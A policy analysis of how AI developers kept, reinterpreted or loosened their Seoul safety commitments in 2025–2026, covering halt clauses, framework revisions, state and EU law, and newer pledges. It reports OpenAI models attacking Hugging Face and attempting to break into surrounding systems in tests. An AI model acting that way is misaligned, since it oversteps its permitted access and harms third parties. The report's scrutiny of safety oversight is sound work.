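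OpenAI reported some of the test results behind its decision on Astra. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

These are large improvements, and Astra has other layers of protection that can catch what the model does not refuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 8.5% meets the standard.

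### Whether any company has invoked its halt clause

OpenAI came closest, in the summer of 2026. The sequence was as follows:

- **After the July attack:** OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
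- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.
- **18 August:** OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
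- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model, as it announced in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

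It is less clear whether OpenAI was carrying out its halt clause. At Critical, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It may have specified those safeguards by 7 August, in which case the narrowest reading of the clause no longer required a halt. OpenAI's explanations also differ. In August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause to that incident.

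The halt clause in paragraph IV has a narrower trigger. It forbids development altogether only when mitigations cannot keep a model's risks below the threshold. OpenAI decided that its mitigations could do so, and released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. By OpenAI's own account, then, the halt clause did not apply, and the company followed the part of paragraph IV that lets it continue once it judges the residual risk acceptable.

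Anthropic took a different position that August. It said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause.

Microsoft, Meta and G42 also had provisions for halting development, but are not known to have used them. Their models may never have come near a threshold, or one of the companies may have stopped training a dangerous model and told nobody, since paragraph VII allows a company to withhold commercially sensitive details.

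## How the frameworks were rewritten after publication

Since the Paris summit, companies have expanded their safety frameworks to cover new dangers and include more reporting and some outside review, but several have weakened or removed what they had written about stopping. Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

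The Commitments let companies revise their frameworks if they publicly explain what changed and why, so weakening a framework is not automatically a breach. A company breaks this rule if it changes its text without giving reasons. Even a well-explained change may fall short of one of the numbered paragraphs if the new text lacks something that paragraph calls for.

### How to judge a revision

A reader can judge a revision in five steps:

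1. Find the old and new versions. METR's register keeps both, and some companies publish a marked-up comparison.
2. Mark each threshold or duty that the company added, tightened, loosened or removed. A change from "will" to "may" is a loosening.
3. Look for a public reason for each loosening. A general remark about evolving science does not explain why a particular duty disappeared.
4. Check whether the company released a model or reported a worrying test result at about the same time.
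5. Take one model and work out what each version would require the company to do about it.

The timing of a revision can only raise suspicion, because large developers release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release. Applying the old and new frameworks to the same model is more informative, especially after a complete rewrite.

Comparing versions of a framework misses changes that a company makes by reinterpreting its text. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI relied on a clarification in the model's system card, while the framework itself had not changed.

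### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for its thresholds | Putting a model on hold became something a response plan "may involve" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for some large-scale internal use | A fixed limit on the risk score after mitigation; persuasion as a covered risk; a competitor clause added |
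| xAI, August 2025 | A policy in place of the draft | None known |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; approval before some large-scale internal use | Any mention of pausing development; the "2x" benchmark; the names of its three councils |
| xAI, December 2025 | Catastrophe defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where an earlier version used 100 deaths | None known |
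| Meta, after its first version | "Uniquely enable" became "substantially contribute" | "Stop development" |

Google's wording on pausing already left room for alternatives in May 2024, and both 2025 versions weakened it. Neither change looks dramatic alone, but together they removed the topic of pausing from the framework.

SaferAI's comparison of the two 2025 versions also shows that Google removed "2x", meaning a doubling of speed, as its benchmark for accelerated AI research. Without that number, Google could double the pace of its research and still conclude that it had not reached the threshold. Google presented the September version as a strengthening of its framework and explained the additions. It is not known to have explained these deletions, and the lack of explanation is a more straightforward failure under the Commitments than the deletions themselves.

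OpenAI's revision is harder to classify. Under the old framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" after mitigation. Under the new one, it can release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both versions take safeguards into account, so they might lead to the same decision about a given model. But staff previously had to rate the remaining risk on a published scale, and now they only have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI explained the revision in a public post and released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day.

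xAI's revisions mostly tightened its framework, although it started from a draft that bound it to very little. The August version came out in the same month as the late model card for Grok 4, so xAI had released that model with only the expired draft in place. Meta's revision went both ways, since it widened the description of a dangerous model but removed the duty to stop developing one.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

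Anthropic documents changes to its framework better than any other signatory. It keeps every version online and explains each revision, so the ways it has loosened the framework are also the easiest to trace.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the new version, it lengthened the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. But it also tightened the policy by requiring itself to show that a model was far enough from a threshold.

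In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a short revision that excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its level 3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The argument is plausible, but the revision was badly timed because Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3 safeguards.

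According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception into the competitor clause that was still in force in 2025.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment and divided the company's safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to doing alone.

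| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
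| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse AI development, and test models and safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

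Anthropic wrote that it expected to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but it did not guarantee this. It stated no such expectation for new weapons or automated research, and for the latter said only that it broadly expected to lead the industry in reducing risks. Anthropic weakened its earlier promises about more dangerous models but did not lower any safeguard then in use.

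The rewrite also removed a research threshold that Anthropic was close to. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher required an "affirmative case", a document showing how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. The rewrite two weeks later left only the much higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. By then, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, which cover some of the same ground as an affirmative case.

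Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report on the overall risk from its models and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover internal models that could pose significant additional risks. Few other companies describe such models publicly. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models already create much of the risk, it has to say so. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report.

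Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers then see a nearly complete text and publish their comments.

The roadmap sets goals with dates, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. The results by October 2026, which Anthropic lists in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, were mixed:

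- **Attacking its own safeguards:** Anthropic wanted an internal system that found more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reached this goal early. On 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once.
- **Experimental security projects:** The company moved one deadline from May to September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, without having focused on matching physical security.
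- **Alignment:** Anthropic retired the goal of keeping its models in line with its published principles "in its current form". It had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

A binding rule would have made it harder for Anthropic to retire the alignment goal. Anthropic explained the change openly and still runs alignment tests on its models, but it had no replacement goal ready.

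### When Anthropic still promises to delay

What remains of the pause promise is in an appendix on competitors and applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon follow | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
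| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

According to GovAI's account, the main difference from the old clause is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Both conditions for a delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so the policy now favours going ahead when that evidence is uncertain.

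### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the change log in the current version. As of mid-November, version 3.4 was still the latest.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it; clarifies that doubling progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity | Mostly clarification |
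| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; limits guaranteed access to the complete report to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance had it before; narrows the research threshold | Mixed |

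Version 3.3 covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 covered only weapons whose damage would go "far beyond" that, so the new threshold includes smaller disasters. But a model previously crossed the threshold by giving significant help, and it must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is probably a higher bar. Readers have to compare every part of a threshold, because a company could truthfully describe such a change as either a tightening or a loosening by quoting only one part.

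Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest improvement, because the trust can now ask for an outside review that it does not otherwise require. Version 3.1 is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had always been free to pause in the other cases where it wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because a company that paused alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals, though it acknowledged in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". Its other reasons were that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the old structure by setting easy requirements for the higher safety levels, which were still undefined, but thought this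 would betray the policy's purpose.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Outsiders had most wanted the promise to hold in that situation.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing on GovAI's research blog in a personal capacity, initially disliked the new policy but then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the competitor clause to escape it, or drop the promise openly, and they preferred the last option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly halt.

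They were still concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the added reporting, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise. He thanks the company for its honesty but says people had relied on the old policy, including when deciding whether to support Anthropic. He quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and pointed to a bolded sentence on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees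 told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Both critics complained that Anthropic had gained trust from a promise to pause that it later gave up, and thought it should face consequences for this. Neither wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would, and Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable". Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments were still meaningful to some degree because outsiders could verify more of them.

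Holden Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. He is right about the text, but his defence is less convincing as an answer to people who had heard from senior staff that the promise was firm. Mowshowitz also points out that the old clause let Anthropic cross a threshold after a careless rival had done so, while the new policy lets Anthropic cross first. This is a substantive change, so the charge seems fair even if the decision was right.

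In a second post on thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions, but the policy sets no fixed level of risk at which the officer must refuse.

### Whether the change conflicts with paragraph IV

Anthropic satisfied the rule on evolving approaches by publishing a long explanation of its reasons on the day of the change and admitting what had not worked. But the rule concerns how a company's approach develops. If it also let a company drop any numbered promise by explaining why, the Commitments would require only good explanations.

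Paragraph IV calls for an explicit process under which a company continues only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below its threshold. Anthropic's current policy has no such process. Its leaders weigh risks against benefits, and they can go ahead when the absolute risk is high if their own model adds little to it. Approval by the board and the trust makes the procedure stricter than before, but it does not require a halt. Paragraph IV would require a halt even if a close rival had weak safeguards, which is the case where Anthropic does not promise to stop.

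Anthropic could answer that its thresholds now mark the points where developers need stronger safeguards, and no longer the points where a risk becomes intolerable. No model could then exceed an intolerable-risk threshold, because the policy would have none. But paragraph II requires such thresholds, so Anthropic would instead be failing to meet that requirement.

The removal therefore conflicts with what a framework should contain under paragraph IV. It does not prove that Anthropic has broken the halt clause itself, because there is no public evidence that the company has gone ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep tolerable. Editing its own policy also did not cancel the commitments it made to two governments in 2024, and it is not known to have withdrawn from them.

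### The first threshold Anthropic met under the new policy

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its assessment of automated research led to the first serious test of the new system. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

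According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two, the level at which the threshold is met. METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated it. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

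On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model, but readers cannot check the trend without the forecasts that Anthropic has kept private.

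For its nearest equivalent to this threshold, version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. The current policy recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to pursue research, monitoring and testing. The old requirement might not have applied yet, because it depended on what a model could do, and Anthropic's finding that it had met the threshold rests partly on future models. Still, the rewrite removed a possible obligation to pause, and Anthropic reported meeting the threshold less than nine months later.

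Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down. He also proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, which partly addresses GovAI's criticism.

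The pause is evidence that a company may restrain itself without a rule requiring it to. Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a real cost. By early December the pause was only days old, too soon to tell whether it met his test. Anthropic can also end the pause at any time.

### Whether written limits prevented gradual loosening

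Written limits worked best when the danger was close and the required safeguards were feasible. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its level 3 standard, and it kept that standard in later versions of its framework. OpenAI still had a rule on halting at the Critical threshold when it paused some training in the summer of 2026, but it is unclear whether the rule caused the pause.

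The commitments worked much less well when keeping them might require a long pause. Google weakened its text on pausing over three versions. Anthropic broadened its exception for an extreme emergency into a general clause about competitors, then removed its promise to pause. Both companies still had a framework and could point to new sections in it.

Publication made this loosening visible and let critics quote Anthropic's old wording against it. As a result, the companies with the clearest promises attract the most criticism for changing them, while Mistral has no published framework to weaken. Visibility also depends on someone comparing the versions. Google's deletions drew far less attention than Anthropic's rewrite, partly because Google did not announce them.

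Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first. It would help if companies promised to publish any loosening sixty days in advance, and not to loosen a safeguard while a model that needs it is awaiting release. Tightening could still take effect immediately. These promises would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its level 3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

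## What happens when a company does not comply

The Commitments specify no consequences for companies that break them and name nobody to monitor compliance. The British government still lists the signatories that never published a framework. Since 2025, however, California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the Commitments into legal duties for the largest developers. The two American laws mainly require a company to follow the framework it has written. The European rules also require a company to hold back a model if it finds the risks unacceptable.

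### Pressure without penalties

Without a regulator, pressure on a company has to come from critics, employees, investors or customers. There is some evidence that this pressure gets companies to publish documents, but very little that it changes their decisions about models.

Critics had some success in getting companies to publish late safety reports. xAI and Google both published theirs after complaints, although Google had already said that a report would follow, so the critics may only have made it appear sooner. Criticism did not lead Mistral or Zhipu to publish frameworks, or Anthropic and Google to restore the promises to pause that they had removed.

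Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity for months before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI paused some of its training only after the attack.

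Investors have influenced what a company discloses. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, and apparently made no separate public announcement. Companies selling shares must by law describe important risks, which probably explains the difference. The same requirement led Anthropic to warn in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Neither disclosure shows that investors made Anthropic more cautious.

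No customer is known to have left a signatory because it broke its Seoul promise. A business choosing a model can easily compare price and performance, but it would have to read the company's framework and several system cards to find a breach.

Companies can also be challenged under existing law. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack, and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Such a case concerns harm that has already happened, so it would not help against a company whose dangerous model happened to cause none. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could also treat a false safety promise as deceptive. But Duball notes that President Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

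### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 comes closest to the central Seoul promise. As quoted by METR, it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's RAISE Act now has largely the same requirements. In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

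| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Largely the same developers, if their models are available in New York | Code signatories with a "systemic risk" model on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations |
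| Must the company publish it? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | It goes to the EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law set thresholds? | No, the company does | No, the company does | No, but the company's must be measurable |
| Does the law require a halt? | No | No | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
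| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The European Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |

SB 53 also covers the promise, made in the opening statement of the Commitments, to explain changes publicly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google's unexplained deletions of September 2025 came before the law took effect, but Google would have to publish a justification for a similar change today. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

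New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban resembled the halt clause in paragraph IV but was stricter in one way, because a court could have judged which risks were unreasonable. Later amendments, which brought the law into line with California's, removed the ban and lowered the penalties.

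The EU's code contains the strongest counterpart to paragraph IV. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The company makes the first judgement, but under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order the provider to restrict or recall it, and nobody has comparable powers under the Commitments.

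A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025. It must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one relevant to the Seoul commitments.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and an investigation brings its own costs and bad publicity. Even so, a $1 million fine is unlikely to determine whether a leading developer delays a major model.

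Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and has issued a subpoena, but no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. No European fine over a safety framework is known either, which is unsurprising because the Commission has had the power to impose one for only four months.

### Whether federal law will displace the state laws

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. There have been several attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would need courts to rule against the laws, and no ruling against either one is known.

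Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that a newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties and from OpenAI. The bill would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process.

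The prospects for a federal law may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have recently published proposals for AI regulation. Gates wants a standalone AI regulator and compulsory safety disclosures. A federal law could add an enforceable requirement to halt, but it could also replace the duties in state law with weaker ones, so its clause on state law will matter as much as its safety rules.

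### Three signatories under these laws

OpenAI, based in California, has published a framework. Mistral AI, a French company that sells in Europe, has no public framework. 01.AI, based in Beijing, has none either and is about as little subject to California and EU law as any signatory. The next table assumes that Mistral has a model covered by the EU's systemic risk rules and that 01.AI has no such model on the European market.

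| Seoul promise | OpenAI | Mistral AI | 01.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Enforceable in California | At most a public summary, under EU rules | Not enforceable |
| Set testable thresholds | California requires a description; the EU code requires them to be measurable | Must be measurable under the EU code | Not enforceable |
| Follow the framework | Enforceable in California and the EU | Enforceable in the EU | Not enforceable |
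| Halt if safeguards are inadequate | Enforceable in the EU; in California, only as far as OpenAI's legal framework promises it | Enforceable in the EU | Not enforceable |
| Explain changes publicly | Enforceable in California | Must explain them to the AI Office, not the public | Not enforceable |

OpenAI's rule on halting at the Critical threshold is in its main framework, not in the separate document it wrote for California. If only the California document counts as its legal framework, the attorney general may be unable to enforce that rule. No court has settled the question, but OpenAI has called its main framework the foundation of its approach, which would help a prosecutor argue that the two documents belong together.

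California or EU officials can fine OpenAI for conduct that breaches the Seoul commitments only if they show that it also broke SB 53 or the AI Act. For example, a breach of paragraph VIII could lead to a fine only if OpenAI had also failed to describe its use of outside evaluators as California requires.

Mistral's clearest breach was that it did not publish a framework. European law does less to enforce that promise than any of the others. California's law would require Mistral to publish a framework only if it had a large enough model and more than $500 million in revenue.

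The EU's AI Act would apply to 01.AI if the company offered a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, because the Act covers companies based on where they sell, not where they are headquartered. Until then, only concern for its reputation gives 01.AI a reason to keep its Seoul promise. Chinese authorities could impose their own rules, but neither of the governments that announced the Commitments can enforce them in Beijing.

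### How the law can reward a vague framework

When a law holds companies to their own frameworks, those that make precise commitments are more likely to be penalized. Suppose company A promises to withhold any model whose safeguards expert testers can break within 40 hours, while company B says it "may" delay a release "as appropriate". Testers break both companies' safeguards in ten hours, and both companies release their models anyway. Under a law like California's, A has violated its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while B has complied with its own despite doing the same thing.

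A company's lawyers will notice that specific promises make noncompliance easier to show. The dispute over risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards arose because OpenAI had promised, in its document for California, a specific rating in each of four areas. If it had promised only to consider those risks, critics would have found nothing missing.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company gave reasons other than the law, and there is no evidence that the law played a part. But California cannot enforce the promise now that it is no longer in the company's framework.

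Parts of the laws limit vagueness. SB 53 lists topics that a framework has to address, including how the company defines its thresholds. The EU's requirement that thresholds be measurable is a better remedy, provided the AI Office rejects frameworks that do not meet it. Graders such as SaferAI also deduct marks for discretionary language, though a poor grade is a weaker incentive than a fine. A legislature could remove the problem by setting minimum thresholds itself, as Koessler and colleagues' examples from aviation and nuclear power suggest, but there is no agreement yet on what those thresholds should be for AI.

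### The pledges of 2026

Companies kept making voluntary promises after Seoul, but none of the four main pledges of 2026 repeats the commitment to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to halt if safeguards cannot keep a model's risk below them.

| Pledge | Thresholds | Halt | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi commitments, February | No | No | No |
| White House Joint Commitment, September | No | No | Yes |
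| Paris Call, November | No | A means of shutting a model down, but no rule on when to use it | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | None reported | None reported | None reported |

In the New Delhi commitments, made at the AI Impact Summit in India, companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. These aims are useful, but unlike the Seoul commitments, they do not address catastrophic risk.

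The Dumfries House Principles came from a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. The ten principles call for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, and the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A breach of "prudence" would also be hard to identify.

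The Paris Call, which cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, is more concrete. In it, developers promise to build a way to switch off any model they control, including models that are still in training or used only by their own staff. This fills one gap in the Seoul text, which does not explicitly mention internal models. However, the promise only requires developers to have an off switch, so a company could find a model's risks intolerable and keep the model running without breaking it.

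One sentence of the Paris text commits all the signers to strict compliance with safety standards recognised by national authorities, under official oversight and with independent evaluation. But the paragraph on developers only asks them to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

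Accounts differ on who signed the Paris declaration. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Both lists include five of the twenty Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral signed without having published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

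The White House agreement of 29 September 2026 goes furthest on audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all Seoul signatories, signed what Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes four layers of control:

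1. Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

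This is stronger than paragraph VIII of the Commitments, which a company can satisfy by stating that no outsider is involved. It also addresses a weakness SaferAI found in many frameworks, which is that no one is independent enough to challenge executives. But Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already put several of the practices in place.

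The agreement creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding". It later gained deadlines, whereas the Seoul text's only deadline is the Paris summit. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports the same timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. LaCasse could not establish what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

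An audit helps only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. The White House agreement makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for fixing the faults, but does not require the company to keep a model off the market until the committee is satisfied.
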